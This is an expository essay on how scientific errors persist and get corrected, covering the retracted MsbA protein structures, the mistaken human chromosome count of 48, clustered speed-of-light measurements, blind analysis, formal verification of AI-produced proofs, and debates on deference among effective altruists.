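Suppose the difference implies that the sine is +0.5. The phase is then either 30° or 150° ahead of φ_A, and a common first guess is the average, 90° ahead. Chang's program stored each reflection's strength under its partner's label, which changes the sine to −0.5. The phase now seems to be 30° or 150° behind φ_A, so the guess moves by half a turn, to 90° behind. When this happens to every wave, all the peaks in the map become troughs and vice versa.

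The heavy atoms bring in a second choice. The measurements can't distinguish an arrangement of heavy atoms from its mirror image, so crystallographers have to try both. (Strictly, the second arrangement is the first one inverted through a point, which has the same handedness as a mirror image.) Wang and colleagues work out what each combination produces:

| Sign of the difference | Heavy-atom arrangement | Map |
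|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | The protein |
| Correct | Mirror image | Mirror image of the protein, with peaks and troughs exchanged |
| Flipped | Correct | The protein, with peaks and troughs exchanged |
| Flipped | Mirror image | Mirror image of the protein |

In the second and third rows, the protein lies in the troughs. A routine clean-up step then removes the troughs and leaves nothing interpretable. In the fourth row, the two errors partly cancel, and every phase φ becomes −φ. Since cos(−φ − 2πh·r) = cos(φ + 2πh·r), the map shows at r the density that belongs at −r, so it looks like a protein but has the wrong handedness.

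A crystallographer with correct data therefore tries both arrangements, gets one good map and one useless one, and keeps the good one. The same thing happens with flipped data, except that the good map is a mirror image. There was even less warning with MsbA, because the repeating unit of its crystal contained two osmium atoms, and a pair of similar atoms looks the same after inversion through its midpoint. There was no second arrangement to try, so there was no useless map.

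Proteins consist of amino acids of one handedness, and their chains coil into right-handed helices. In a sharp map, left-handed helices would reveal the error. But the first MsbA map had a resolution of only 4.5 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), too coarse to show clearly which way the helices coiled. The group built ordinary right-handed helices into left-handed features. The map also had gaps, and they joined some of the helices in the wrong order, so essentially every atom in the model was misplaced.

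### Five papers from one program

The three structures of MsbA did not confirm one another on the sign, even though each of the later ones had its own crystals and its own measurements. A program that always flips the sign makes the second structure agree with the first just as reliably as a correct program does, so their agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1, like the opinion of the surgeon who copies Dr. Lin. Measuring more crystals could reduce random errors in the data, but it left the sign error in place.

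The structures weren't independent in other ways either. In *Analysis of errors in the structure determination of MsbA*, Jeffrey (2009) found it evident that the earlier models had biased how the group interpreted its later maps, much as an accepted chromosome number can influence someone counting chromosomes.

According to Miller, Chang had inherited the program from another laboratory. Chang told Jeffrey that its source code was unavailable. He told Gawrylewski, in *Retractions unsettle structural bio*, that about ten lines of the program had caused the trouble. He said he had considered its output as trustworthy as a social security number and "didn't question it then."

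### Results that conflicted with the structures

By the time Chang retracted the work, other researchers had cited the 2001 paper in 364 publications, by Miller's count from Google Scholar. Gawrylewski put the total for all five papers at 729. Some researchers clearly relied on the structure, though a citation alone doesn't prove that. Marwan Al-Shawi, a biochemist at the University of Virginia, had used MsbA to build computer models of a human transporter involved in cancer drug resistance. After the retraction, he held back several manuscripts he had been about to submit.

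The error also harmed researchers whose experiments disagreed with the structures. David Clarke of the University of Toronto told Miller that his team had struggled to get journals to accept biochemical studies that contradicted the MsbA structure. Clarke, who also sat on grant panels, said applicants whose preliminary results disagreed with Chang's papers "were given a rough time". In *And the second shall be first*, Petsko (2007) wrote that he knew of at least one scientist whose application failed because his biochemical data didn't match the structures.

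These biochemical results were independent feedback because the experiments did not use Chang's program. Someone who trusted the structure could still understandably dismiss each one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a referee is 95% confident in the structure and receives a paper whose result is four times as likely if the structure is wrong. The odds in favour of the structure fall from 19 to 1 to 4.75 to 1, or 83%, so the referee still has reason to suspect the experiment. But if four independent experiments give equally strong results, the odds fall to 19 to 256, or about 7%. If four referees each see one paper and reject it for contradicting an established structure, no one gets to see all four.

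Petsko holds that the only reliable test of a protein structure is whether it makes sense given what is already known about the molecule. That test would sometimes count against a correct structure that overturned older beliefs, but it would have worked well here, and using it didn't require understanding the crystallography.

### Why the doubters couldn't prove it

Several biochemists suspected an error. Christopher Higgins, who studied ABC transporters at Imperial College London, told Gawrylewski that his group had looked at the structure and "knew it was wrong, but couldn't prove why". Their biochemical data suggested that the parts of the protein fitted together differently. But the data couldn't show where the crystallographers had gone wrong, and in 2001 there was no other structure of a whole ABC transporter to compare with Chang's.

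In 2002, Kaspar Locher and Douglas Rees published the structure of another transporter, BtuCD, which carries vitamin B12 into *E. coli*. *Structures of ABC transporters*, a later review, treats this structure as the real start of the field. BtuCD didn't look like MsbA, and Stephan reported in *A Tale of Two Transporters*, a 2003 magazine article, that this puzzled people. But the mismatch could have been a real difference between the two proteins, because BtuCD brings a substance into the cell while MsbA moves one out, and biologists already knew that the membrane-spanning parts of these transporters vary a great deal.

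For EmrE, another group had published a structure in 2003 using electron microscopy, and Chang's X-ray structures of 2004 and 2005 were completely different from it (Korkhov and Tate, 2009, *An emerging consensus for the structure of EmrE*). The conflict showed that at least one of the two methods had gone wrong, but not which one.

The most direct check would have been to repeat Chang's calculation. After the retraction, Terwilliger, a crystallographer at Los Alamos, wrote to a crystallographers' mailing list that others could have found the problem if the group had deposited the data on the differences between partner reflections. Those data might not have been enough, because the program had already flipped the sign in any data it processed. Someone reanalysing them would have got the same mirror-image map and would still have had to notice that its handedness was wrong. Terwilliger thought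 the original detector images could also have helped. They would have let another laboratory start again without Chang's program.

Outsiders often lacked the full models too. For some structures, the group deposited only one atom per amino acid, which made it hard to judge how well the details fitted the data.

Part of MsbA resembled a protein fragment whose structure was already known, so comparing the two might have exposed the error. Jeffrey tried this afterwards, counting how many positions in each model could be lined up with the known fragment. For *E. coli* MsbA, 90 positions matched in the correct structure and only 44 in the wrong one. But for *Salmonella* MsbA, the wrong structure matched slightly better, with 195 positions against 176. Jeffrey suggests that the result may be biased because the group knew about the resemblance when it built the models. If they had used the known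 fragment as a guide, a good match to it would be little evidence that the rest was right.

### The structure from Zurich

In September 2006 Roger Dawson and Locher, by then at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Zurich, published the structure of Sav1866, an ABC transporter from the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus*. Like MsbA, it moves substances out of the cell. The two proteins were similar enough that a large difference between their structures would be suspicious, and the Sav1866 structure was more detailed.

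Locher told Miller that when he viewed Sav1866 and Chang's *Salmonella* structure together on a screen, he realised within minutes that MsbA was inverted. Petsko adds that Sav1866 agreed with the existing biochemical evidence, while Chang's structures didn't. Anyone comparing the two transporters therefore had a second reason to think Chang's was the wrong one.

Chang read the paper and quickly traced the fault to the program. He and his colleagues retracted the three *Science* papers that December and the other two soon afterwards. Rees, who had supervised both Chang and Locher, said that Chang's measurements were good but the software had thrown everything off. The group published corrected structures in late 2007.

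The error came to light partly because Locher's group finished its project even though Chang had apparently beaten them by five years. Petsko argues that journals reward the first report of a finding too much and the second too little. A laboratory that accepted the structure of MsbA as settled would have had little reason to spend years on a close relative.

### Whether the laboratory could have caught it

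Brian Matthews, a crystallographer, argued in *Five retracted structure reports* (2007) that Chang's group should have noticed the error. Flipping the sign when the heavy atoms are correctly placed gives a meaningless map. Matthews accepted that a mirror-image map can sometimes arise, but held that getting one "should immediately signal that an error had occurred" (quoted in Proteopedia's *Retractions and Fraud*). In his view, nobody with data of this kind should ever have to choose between a map and its mirror image.

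Jeffrey tested how far a laboratory could get with flipped data. He took measurements from two proteins with known structures and wrote a short program that reversed only the sign. He then ran the original and flipped data through the same widely used software.

The first protein had a sharp map, with a resolution of 1.8 ångströms. The statistics that crystallographers normally use to monitor their progress were almost the same for the correct and flipped versions. The two maps were equally good but mirror images of each other, and the model that fitted the flipped map contained amino acids of the wrong handedness. A second software package behaved the same way. Switching packages at this stage doesn't help, because both start from data that are already wrong.

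The second protein was closer to Chang's case, with a resolution of 3.8 ångströms. Again, no one could tell the two versions apart from the statistics. A person looking at the map could still see which way the helices turned, but when Jeffrey recalculated the map at 4.5 ångströms, the resolution of the first MsbA study, the direction became very difficult to see.

So the usual statistics gave Chang's group no warning when they calculated the map, but the model they built into it did. Crystallographers measure how badly a model fits by comparing the amplitudes it predicts with the measured ones. They also calculate this mismatch separately for some measurements they set aside while adjusting the model, and call the result the "free R factor". In Jeffrey's judgement, the free R factor for MsbA was high enough to justify scepticism.

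The group attributed the poor fit to disorder in the crystal, so they replaced the single model with 16 copies that could each shift a little. This lowered the free R factor by seven percentage points. But a more flexible model can fit almost any data better, and the gap between the free R factor and the ordinary one grew from 7 to 11 points, a sign of overfitting. The crystal also contained several near-identical copies of the protein, so the measurements set aside at random to calculate the free R factor were not fully independent of those used to fit the model.

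Jeffrey concluded that the group should have caught the error when they interpreted the map, and suspected that they cared more about getting the free R factor into a publishable range than about checking the fit. Locher was more sympathetic. He thought Chang had been under immense pressure to publish first, and would probably have found the mistake if he had waited for a sharper map.

The laboratory couldn't have found the flipped sign from the phasing statistics, but the poor fit and the conflicting biochemistry were good reasons to look for a fault. Even without the source code or any doubts about MsbA, the group could have done a simple test. They could have run data from a protein of known structure through the program, at a resolution high enough to show its handedness, and checked whether it came out the right way round. Wang and colleagues say that this kind of inversion can now arise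 only from programs that nobody has properly validated, and Jeffrey recommends using widely distributed, well-tested ones. An error in such a program would spread to more laboratories, but more people would also be running the program on problems whose answers they know.

### Sign errors and machine-checked proofs in 2026

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by one of its AI models on unsolved mathematics problems. It withdrew three of them less than 24 hours later, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界, reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and that the other two were withdrawn because they relied on related constructions. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts.

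A written proof sets out its steps, so a mathematician can find a wrong sign by reading it. Readers of Chang's papers could see only the program's output. The quick withdrawal doesn't show that the remaining manuscripts are sound, however, because somebody still has to read each of them closely enough to find any errors.

Nobody could do that for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released on November 20, 2026. Alpöge made it with Claude, the company's AI, and it runs to 17 million lines. Reading one line a second without a break would take about 197 days. But the proof is in Lean, a formal language in which a program can check that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026)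 certified the proof as correct. (Mathlib is a large shared library of mathematics in Lean.)

A checker of this kind removes the need to trust Alpöge or Claude, because a wrong sign anywhere in the 17 million lines would make a step fail. But the checker is itself a trusted program and could have a fault like the one in Chang's laboratory. The communities therefore used several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages. Two come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof, provided standard set theory is sound. The checkers worked on an exported copy, so any malicious code in the original files couldn't interfere with them.

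Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, also confirmed that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. This rules out a proof that works only because someone added the conclusion as an axiom.

None of these checks shows that the theorem means what people think it means. The Riemann hypothesis is that the zeta function, which is closely connected with the primes, equals zero only at points whose real part is 1/2, apart from some well-understood exceptions. Suppose the formal statement mistakenly covered only points with a real part greater than 1. The zeta function is never zero there, so the statement would be trivially true. Every checker would rightly accept a proof of it, but the Riemann hypothesis would still be open.

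Guarding against this takes people who know what the hypothesis should say. Mathlib already contained a formal statement of it, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches that statement exactly. The release also proves results about related functions, called Dirichlet L-functions, and supplies its own statements of them. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through these statements clause by clause. In two of them, a strict inequality excludes points where the functions are zero but the real part isn't 1/2. A reader has to know about those points to see why the inequality is needed.

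## The human chromosome count, 1923 to 1956

Readers of Chang's papers couldn't see the program with the sign error. Cytologists, the biologists who study cells, were in a much better position to check the human chromosome count, because they had microscopes and could count for themselves. Several did, and for over thirty years they reported 48 instead of the correct number, 46.

### Painter's count

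Chromosomes are the threadlike bodies that carry a cell's genes. The first human counts, from the 1890s on, were around 24. According to Kevles's *Human Chromosomes* (1985), cytologists used tissue from corpses, in which the chromosomes quickly clump together. The Belgian cytologist Hans von Winiwarter used fresh tissue from surgery and in 1912 reported 47 chromosomes in men and 48 in women.

Theophilus Painter, a zoologist at the University of Texas, began studying the human chromosome count around 1920. He used tissue from three patients whom doctors had castrated at a Texas state institution. His short note *The Y-Chromosome in Mammals* (May 1921) reported counts from 45 to 48, with only 46 in the clearest cells so far. He had also found that men have both an X and a Y chromosome, which made an even number likely, so he expected either 46 or 48. He wanted to study many more cells before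 deciding, and offered to send samples to any experienced cytologist who wished to check.

Later in 1921 Painter told a colleague that his best counts now gave 48 and that he felt confident this was correct. Kevles suggests some reasons for the change: 48 matched von Winiwarter's figure for women, and Painter saw 24 chromosomes in cells that should have had half the full number. Glass (1990), a former student of Painter's, says in the memoir *Theophilus Shickel Painter* that some cells seemed to show 46 and others 48, and that Painter went by his "best cell". Painter published 48 in a full report in 1923. Other cytologists confirmed it, and dozens of textbooks repeated it, including one by Glass.

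### Why counting was hard

Individual chromosomes are visible only while a cell is dividing, so cytologists needed fresh tissue with many dividing cells. Painter's generation embedded the tissue in paraffin and cut it into thin slices. The blade often split one cell's chromosomes across two or three slices. The cytologist had to add up the counts from each slice, and could easily count a chromosome twice if the blade had cut it in half. Within a slice, the chromosomes lay across one another, which Kevles compares to noodles in soup, so an L-shape might be one bent chromosome or two straight ones.

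The cytologist Tao-Chiuh Hsu later examined some of Painter's slides. He could not make sense of them and was amazed that Painter had come so close to the correct count. Anyone who had accepted Painter's offer of samples would have had the same difficulty.

These difficulties explain why the counts varied, but not why they settled on 48. Glass suggests that some of Painter's patients may have had extra chromosomes, since people with mental disorders sometimes do. That wouldn't explain why other laboratories found 48 in tissue from other people. Carr (2020), in *Painter karyotype*, attributes the two extra chromosomes in the count to a narrow point in one pair, which makes it look like two pairs joined end to end. This could have misled many observers in the same way, so their errors would have been correlated even if none of them had heard of Painter. But cytologists did expect 48, and events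 in the 1950s show how much this expectation mattered.

### Hsu's clearer slides

In 1952 Hsu was a young researcher at the University of Texas medical branch in Galveston. He was astonished to find some slides of cultured spleen cells on which the chromosomes lay neatly apart. On the next slides they were tangled again. He spent months varying the procedure to find out why, and in April he added distilled water to the salt solution he rinsed the cells in. The diluted solution made the cells swell and freed the chromosomes from the fibres that hold them during division. Hsu guessed that the first slides had gone through such a rinse by accident.

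Hsu could now see human chromosomes much more clearly than Painter had, but he still reported 48. He was studying their structure, not checking their number. In many cells, he recalled, "I had difficulty in getting the count to equal 48", but he managed it. The difficulty was evidence against 48, but Hsu treated it as a problem with his counting. He later compared himself to a football player who intercepts the ball, runs 40 yards and fumbles just short of the goal line.

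### 265 cells from four embryos

Joe Hin Tjio and Albert Levan, working in Lund in Sweden, weren't looking for a new number either. They wanted to describe the chromosomes of human lung cells in detail. They grew the cells in culture, as Hsu had, and shortened his rinse to a minute or two because a longer one blurred the outlines. They also made two other changes:

- **Colchicine**, a plant extract, stops cells partway through division, so there are more cells to count. It also shortens the chromosomes, which then overlap less.
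- **Squashing** the cells flat under glass, instead of slicing them, spreads all of a cell's chromosomes in one plane.

In *The Chromosome Number of Man* (1956), Tjio and Levan reported finding 46 chromosomes in 261 of 265 dividing cells from four embryos. The other four cells were doubtful cases in which they counted 47 or 48, perhaps because one or two stray chromosomes had been pressed in among the rest.

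They acknowledged that lung tissue might lose two chromosomes as it forms, but thought this unlikely because regenerating liver in mice and rats keeps the full set. They declined to state that the human number is 46 until someone had checked the cells that give rise to sperm. Charles Ford and John Hamerton, at Harwell in England, soon checked these cells and also found 46.

The paper mentions a study of liver cells from human embryos that Eva Hansen-Melander, Yngve Melander and Stig Kullander had begun the previous spring. They repeatedly counted 46 chromosomes, but they trusted the textbooks over their own counts and suspended the work because they couldn't find all 48. In an earlier study of cultured cells, Levan had analysed one cell with 48 chromosomes and mistakenly accepted that as the normal number because it agreed with the textbooks.

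Tjio and Levan added that an excellent photograph by Hsu, printed in a 1953 book, fitted a count of 46 better than 48. They thought the same of many other published photographs of human chromosomes.

### Judging the slides by the accepted number

Cytologists had a sensible reason to distrust low counts, because a count below the true number often meant that chromosomes had hidden behind one another or been lost in preparation. But to recognise a low count they had to know the true number, and they used Painter's figure of 48. They therefore judged a preparation by whether it gave 48, and treated a count of 46 as a sign that it had failed.

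Suppose, using invented numbers, that 60% of cells show the true chromosome count, 10% show the other of the two candidates (46 and 48), and 30% show something else. A cytologist examines 100 cells and keeps only those that show 48.

| True number | Cells showing 46 | Cells showing 48 | Cells showing something else | Counts kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 10 | 60 | 30 | 60, all of them 48 |
| 46 | 60 | 10 | 30 | 10, all of them 48 |

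In both cases the published counts are unanimous, but the cytologist threw away 40 cells in one and 90 in the other, and nobody published those numbers. The liver group noticed that something was badly wrong, since they gave up the study, but they blamed their material. A reader who knew of their counts, Hsu's trouble in reaching 48 and the older photographs might have questioned that count years earlier. Tjio and Levan heard about the liver study only after reaching their own conclusion.

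The mistaken count of 48 also led physicians to discount evidence. Kevles describes how Paul Polani, at Guy's Hospital in London, suspected that women with Turner's syndrome have only one X chromosome. In 1955 he and a colleague managed to count 45 chromosomes in one sample. They mistrusted the result, partly because they expected a person missing one chromosome to have 47. The normal number is 46, so such a person has 45. They were also cautious because their samples were few and poor.

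In 1952 Ursula Mittwoch, at University College London, counted 24 chromosomes in the sex cells of a man with Down's syndrome. This was half the accepted number of 48, so it seemed to show that the syndrome didn't come from a chromosomal disorder. Had she known that the correct number was 46, half of which is 23, she might have taken the same count as a sign of an extra chromosome. But she was inexperienced at such work and may have reached 24 because she expected it. Kean (2025) reports in *The Art of Counting Chromosomes* that French scientists proved three years after Tjio's discovery that Down's syndrome results from an extra copy of chromosome 21.

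Tjio and Levan also disregarded low counts. They often counted fewer than 46 chromosomes, but always in cells that seemed damaged. This was more defensible, because one can look for damage without knowing the count. In many cases they also squashed a single cell while watching through the microscope, and saw that no chromosomes escaped. Still, a cell may seem more damaged to someone who has just counted 44 chromosomes in it. Deciding which cells were intact before counting any would have been safest.

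Harper (2006), in *The discovery of the human chromosome number in Lund, 1955–1956*, gives weight to both the new techniques and the influence of accepted conclusions on how people read later results. The evidence supports both. With Painter's slides, even an unprejudiced observer might have hesitated between 46 and 48. But Hsu's experience and the liver study show that better slides weren't enough to correct people who were sure of the answer.

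*Counting human chromosomes before 1960* describes researchers who kept counting 48 until they had retrained themselves on the new images. After that, the field agreed on 46 within a few years, almost without dissent. The photograph in Tjio and Levan's paper probably helped. De Chadarevian (2015), in *Chromosome Photography and the Human Karyotype*, finds that the photograph first served to prove the quality of their preparations. Readers could see that the chromosomes lay apart, so they no longer needed the expected number to judge whether the slide was good.

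### Measurements of physical constants

A single case doesn't show how often such errors happen. Physical constants make a better test because physicists measure the same quantity repeatedly, estimate their own error, and later get much more precise values for comparison. *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff 2002, first published in 1986) examined how well those error estimates had held up.

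The economist Robin Hanson gives their main figures on the blog Overcoming Bias. If physicists judge their errors correctly, the true value should fall outside a 98% range 2% of the time. For 306 estimates of particle properties, it fell outside 7% of the time, or about 21 times instead of the expected six. In seven other sets of 14 to 40 estimates each, the share ranged from 7% to 57%, with a median of 14%.

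These figures show that physicists were overconfident, but not that they copied one another. An experimenter who overlooks a flaw in the apparatus will also state too small an error, even without seeing anyone else's result. Robert Millikan's 1912 value for the charge of the electron was wrong by three times its stated uncertainty because he used an incorrect figure for the viscosity of air. Showing that the accepted value influenced experimenters requires results that agree with each other more closely than their stated errors allow.

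Measurements of the speed of light did this between 1935 and 1941. The figures below come from Isaac (2022), in *Escape from Zanzibar*. The last column compares them with the modern value of 299,792.458 km/s.

| Measurement | Speed of light (km/s) | Distance from the modern value, in stated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Michelson, Pease and Pearson, 1935 | 299,774 ± 6 | 3.1 |
| Anderson, 1937 | 299,771 ± 15 | 1.4 |
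| Hüttel, 1940 | 299,771 ± 10 | 2.1 |
| Anderson, 1941 | 299,776 ± 14 | 1.2 |
| Essen, 1947 | 299,793 ± 9 | 0.1 |
| Aslakson, 1949 | 299,792.4 ± 2.4 | 0.0 |
| Bergstrand, 1950 | 299,792.7 ± 0.25 | 1.0 |

The first four results are all too low and remarkably close together. A standard check is to divide each result's distance from their weighted average by its stated error, then add up the squares of the four answers. For independent measurements with correctly stated errors, the total should be about 3. Here it is about 0.13, and chance would produce a total that low only about 1% of the time. This calculation treats the stated errors as standard deviations, and Anderson's two measurements weren't fully independent. The stated errors were, if anything, too small, so overstated errors don't explain the low total.

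Because of this agreement, the physicist Raymond Birge recommended 299,776 ± 4 in 1942. In 1957 he reviewed eight results by six investigators using four different methods, and found that they agreed about twice as well as they should have. His explanation was that a new apparatus always has faults, which the experimenter hunts for "until he gets a result close to the accepted value. Then he stops!" Any faults left at that point remain. This resembles what the cytologists did, except that they discarded slides instead of correcting measurements.

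Isaac thinks Birge contributed to the problem himself. Birge had already suggested the same value in 1934, and he later separated the 1935 data into "good" observations, close to the peak, and "bad" ones. The error of ±6 came from the good ones alone. Using the spread of all the data, ±13.3, would have put the modern value 1.4 errors away, which is much less surprising.

Radar provided independent feedback on the official speed of light. During the Second World War, British engineers who guided bombers by timing radio signals found that the official speed gave systematically wrong distances. After the war, Carl Aslakson compared distances from an American radar system with ground surveys. He checked the equipment and the calculations first, and recalculated the speed of light only as a last resort, getting 299,792.4 km/s. Mary Jane Camplair, at the Army Map Service, had independently analysed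 the same discrepancy, and her correction implied 299,792.3 km/s.

Other constants show a similar pattern. Before 1973, six measurements of η₊₋, a quantity that describes a slight asymmetry between matter and antimatter, agreed reasonably well. Later, more accurate measurements differ from the average of those six by about seven standard deviations, and Henrion and Fischhoff report no experimental explanation.

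But Youden, in *Systematic errors in physical constants*, observed that when two laboratories measured the same constant, their results almost always differed by a large multiple of the stated errors, so those laboratories can't all have stopped at the accepted value. The Particle Data Group, which compiles measurements of particles, describes most of its histories as a "dull progression" towards greater precision around values consistent with the earliest data. *Scientific progress goes zig-zag* (2016) quotes this and disagrees that the progression is dull. Overconfidence therefore seems common in physics. Clustering around a wrong value is well documented in a few cases, but how often it happens overall is unknown.

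### Hiding the answer until the method is fixed

Physicists' main remedy is blind analysis, in which they hide the result from themselves until they have settled how to calculate it. Suppose a computer adds a secret number to every measurement of the speed of light. The analyst sees 299,731 and doesn't know whether the real figure is 299,774 or 299,792. Because the analyst can't tell when the result matches the accepted value, they have to decide on other grounds when the corrections are complete. Someone reveals the secret number only after that decision.

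Isaac describes an elaborate version at Fermilab, the American particle physics laboratory, where a large team measured the magnetism of the muon, a heavier relative of the electron. An outsider slightly shifted the rate of the clock that timed the data and kept the size of the shift secret. Six groups then analysed the data separately, each adding a secret shift of its own. When they had finished, they removed their own shifts and compared results. The team asked for the clock's true rate only after it had decided to publish. The result, announced in 2021, differed from the theoretical prediction of the time by 4.2 standard deviations.

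Committing to publish before seeing the count would have helped the liver group most, because they could not then have shelved the study over a result of 46. Cytologists can also hide a cell's species from the person counting its chromosomes. A colleague could have mixed unlabelled human cells with cells from rabbits, which have 44 chromosomes, and hedgehogs, which have 48. Someone who didn't know which cells were human would have had no reason to push the human counts up to 48.

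Blinding removes only the influence of the expected answer. A faulty figure for the viscosity of air or a program that flips a sign gives the same wrong result whether or not the experimenter can see the result. If Carr is right about the narrow point in one pair of chromosomes, a blinded cytologist with Painter's slides might still have counted 48.

Blinding also deprives researchers of a useful warning, because a result far from the accepted value is a good sign of a mistake when that value is correct. They can partly make up for this by first testing the method on samples whose answers are known from other evidence. Once they see their actual result, they are again tempted to favor the accepted value. A team that gets a surprising result will probably look for errors, while one that gets the expected result probably won't. If researchers find an error, they should correct it, but by then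 they know which way the correction moves the result.

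## A research community that defers to its leading thinkers

Radar measurements eventually exposed the error in the accepted value for the speed of light. People who study risks from future technology seldom get such a correction, because the events that would prove them right or wrong haven't happened yet. They have to judge which problems matter and which approaches are promising, and newcomers often take these judgements from a few well-known people.

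Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Their community overlaps with the AI-risk community, which tries to prevent advanced AI from causing a catastrophe. Members of both have publicly debated on the EA Forum and LessWrong how far to defer to outside experts and how far they already defer to one another.

### Counting oneself as one person among many

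Lewis's *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017) argued that you should give your own conviction no more weight than that of one "epistemic peer", someone equally well placed to judge the question. Lewis wanted effective altruists to believe roughly what an idealised consensus of experts would believe, regardless of what they found persuasive themselves.

Lewis's main argument is about symmetry. Adam and Beatrice are peers who have told each other everything they know about a tree. Adam is 80% confident that it's an oak, and Beatrice is 40% confident. Oliver knows nothing about trees, but he knows that the two are equally good judges, so he has no reason to favour either and settles on 60%. Lewis holds that Adam and Beatrice should do the same, because the right response to shared evidence can't depend on which person one happens to be.

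The Brier score measures their gain. If the tree is an oak, Adam's penalty is 0.04 and Beatrice's is 0.36, an average of 0.20, while Oliver's is 0.16. If it isn't, their penalties are 0.64 and 0.16, an average of 0.40, while Oliver's is 0.36. Either way, Oliver's penalty is 0.04 lower than their average. Adam would do better still by keeping to 80% if the tree is an oak, but he doesn't know that it is.

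Lewis denies that this throws evidence away. Adam's 80% already reflects the leaf shapes that persuaded him. If he moves to 60% and then goes back up because of the leaf shapes, he counts them twice.

More peers make the average more accurate. If n people's errors are independent and equally large, the error of their average is one person's error divided by √n, so averaging a hundred people cuts the error to a tenth. Correlated errors reduce the benefit. If the correlation between any two people's errors is r, the error of the average is one person's error multiplied by √(r + (1 − r)/n). When r is 0.25, the error of the average never falls below half of one person's, however many people join.

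Lewis compares your brain to a sundial, and the brains of people who know much more than you do to an atomic clock. Once you have read the clock, the sundial adds practically nothing. He therefore recommends finding the group best qualified to answer a question and believing whatever its members agree on. If they disagree, you shouldn't be confident of any answer.

Someone who has found a bias in the experts must still explain why their own judgement is better, because an amateur may have the same bias and less knowledge. Someone who thinks they have evidence that the experts lack should publish it and see whether the experts change their minds. If few do, Lewis says, the evidence was probably weaker than it seemed. Someone who defers can look for an expert's error this way, but the experts still decide whether it is one. The biochemists whose results contradicted Chang's protein structures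 would have failed this test for years.

Lewis grants that mavericks are sometimes right. But the people he has seen praised for this remind him of venture capitalists, because their bold guesses succeed more often than chance and still usually fail. When such a person attacks a consensus, Lewis would be somewhat less confident in it but still side with it.

Only a minority of philosophers accept views like Lewis's, so a modest person should apparently give up modesty. Lewis has no full answer to this problem and exempts the rule from itself.

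### Institutions that can't correct their mistakes

Yudkowsky, who did much to found the AI-risk community, objected to this kind of modesty in *Inadequacy and Modesty* (2017), the opening chapter of his book *Inadequate Equilibria*. He argued that some institutions correct their mistakes far more reliably than others, and that modest people don't look for the difference.

Anyone who finds a systematic error in share prices can make a lot of money by trading on it, and the trades push prices towards the right level. Yudkowsky therefore accepts the market's short-term prices as his own beliefs and distrusts any impulse to disagree. But he thought the Bank of Japan was costing the country trillions of dollars by creating too little money. Its governors earned no bonus when the economy grew, and nobody else could set the money supply. Investors who saw the mistake could take it into account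 when they traded but couldn't fix it, so it could last for years.

A modest amateur who disagrees with a central bank concludes that they have probably missed something. Yudkowsky would first ask whether someone who noticed the bank's mistake could have corrected it and would have gained by doing so. If not, the lack of a correction is poor evidence that the bank is right.

In 2013 a new governor, Haruhiko Kuroda, set out to double the money supply. Yudkowsky reports that real output, which had been falling, then grew by 2.3%. One country's growth over a short period is weak evidence about a policy, and a later post, *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria*, disputes the example. The economist Scott Sumner, whose blog Yudkowsky had relied on, still thinks the new policy raised output, but he thinks the figure of trillions is too high.

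Yudkowsky was deferring too. He had read several economists' blogs and trusted writers whose predictions had come true and whose logic he could follow, rather than working out Japanese monetary policy from scratch. Nobel laureates had also criticised the Bank, so someone using Lewis's rule could have reached the same conclusion by treating academic economists, rather than the Bank's board, as the experts.

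Lewis admits that choosing the right group of experts can be hard. In the early 1940s, an outsider who asked whether vastly more powerful explosives were coming would probably have heard "no" from explosives experts and "yes" from the physicists building the atomic bomb. To choose between them, the outsider would have had to decide whether the question was really about explosives or about physics.

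People must also decide who their peers are. Yudkowsky recalls that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a younger researcher, asked why he didn't move towards the later dates that other capable people were predicting for human-level AI, often around 2050. Yudkowsky answered that he didn't consider those people his epistemic peers. Many forecasters have since moved to much earlier dates, so on this question his judgement looks better than theirs. But anyone who dislikes a consensus can give the same answer, and it is a good one only if they have a reason besides the disagreement itself to rate the others lower.

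Elsewhere in the book, Yudkowsky describes why he came to rate his colleague Anna Salamon higher. He had spent about two months writing a script for teaching people to ignore sunk costs (costs they can no longer recover). Salamon had heard his reasons and advised improvising a lesson to see what happened, but he assumed he was more likely to be right. When someone finally used the script, it failed badly. He concluded that he was no better than she was at judging which of them was thinking more clearly. After that he hesitated to disagree with her, especially when she had heard his reasons and wasn't persuaded. He deferred because of independent feedback, the script's failure, and he could stop if later results went the other way.

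### How sensible people can all copy a mistake

Deference can make each member of a group more accurate and still prevent the group from finding its errors. The economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed this in 1992 with a model of an "information cascade", in which people have good reason to ignore their own evidence and copy those who chose before them. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) reviews the model and the research that followed.

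Suppose researchers choose one after another between two approaches, A and B. At the start, each approach is equally likely to be the better one. Each researcher has private evidence that points to the better approach two times in three, independently of everyone else's. They see earlier choices but not the evidence behind them. If the earlier choices and a researcher's own evidence balance out, the researcher follows their own evidence.

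Maya chooses first and follows her own evidence, which points to A. If Noor's evidence also points to A, Noor chooses A. If it points to B, it exactly cancels what Noor learned from Maya's choice, so Noor follows it and chooses B. In both cases, onlookers can tell what Noor's evidence was.

Suppose they both choose A. Each piece of evidence favours A by 2 to 1, so the two together favour it by 4 to 1. If Omar's evidence points to B, the odds fall to 2 to 1, and A is still 67% likely to be better. Omar should therefore choose A whatever his evidence is. Pia then learns nothing from his choice, just as she would learn nothing from the agreement of a surgeon who copies Dr. Lin. She faces the same 4 to 1 odds as Omar, so she copies as well, and so does everyone after her.

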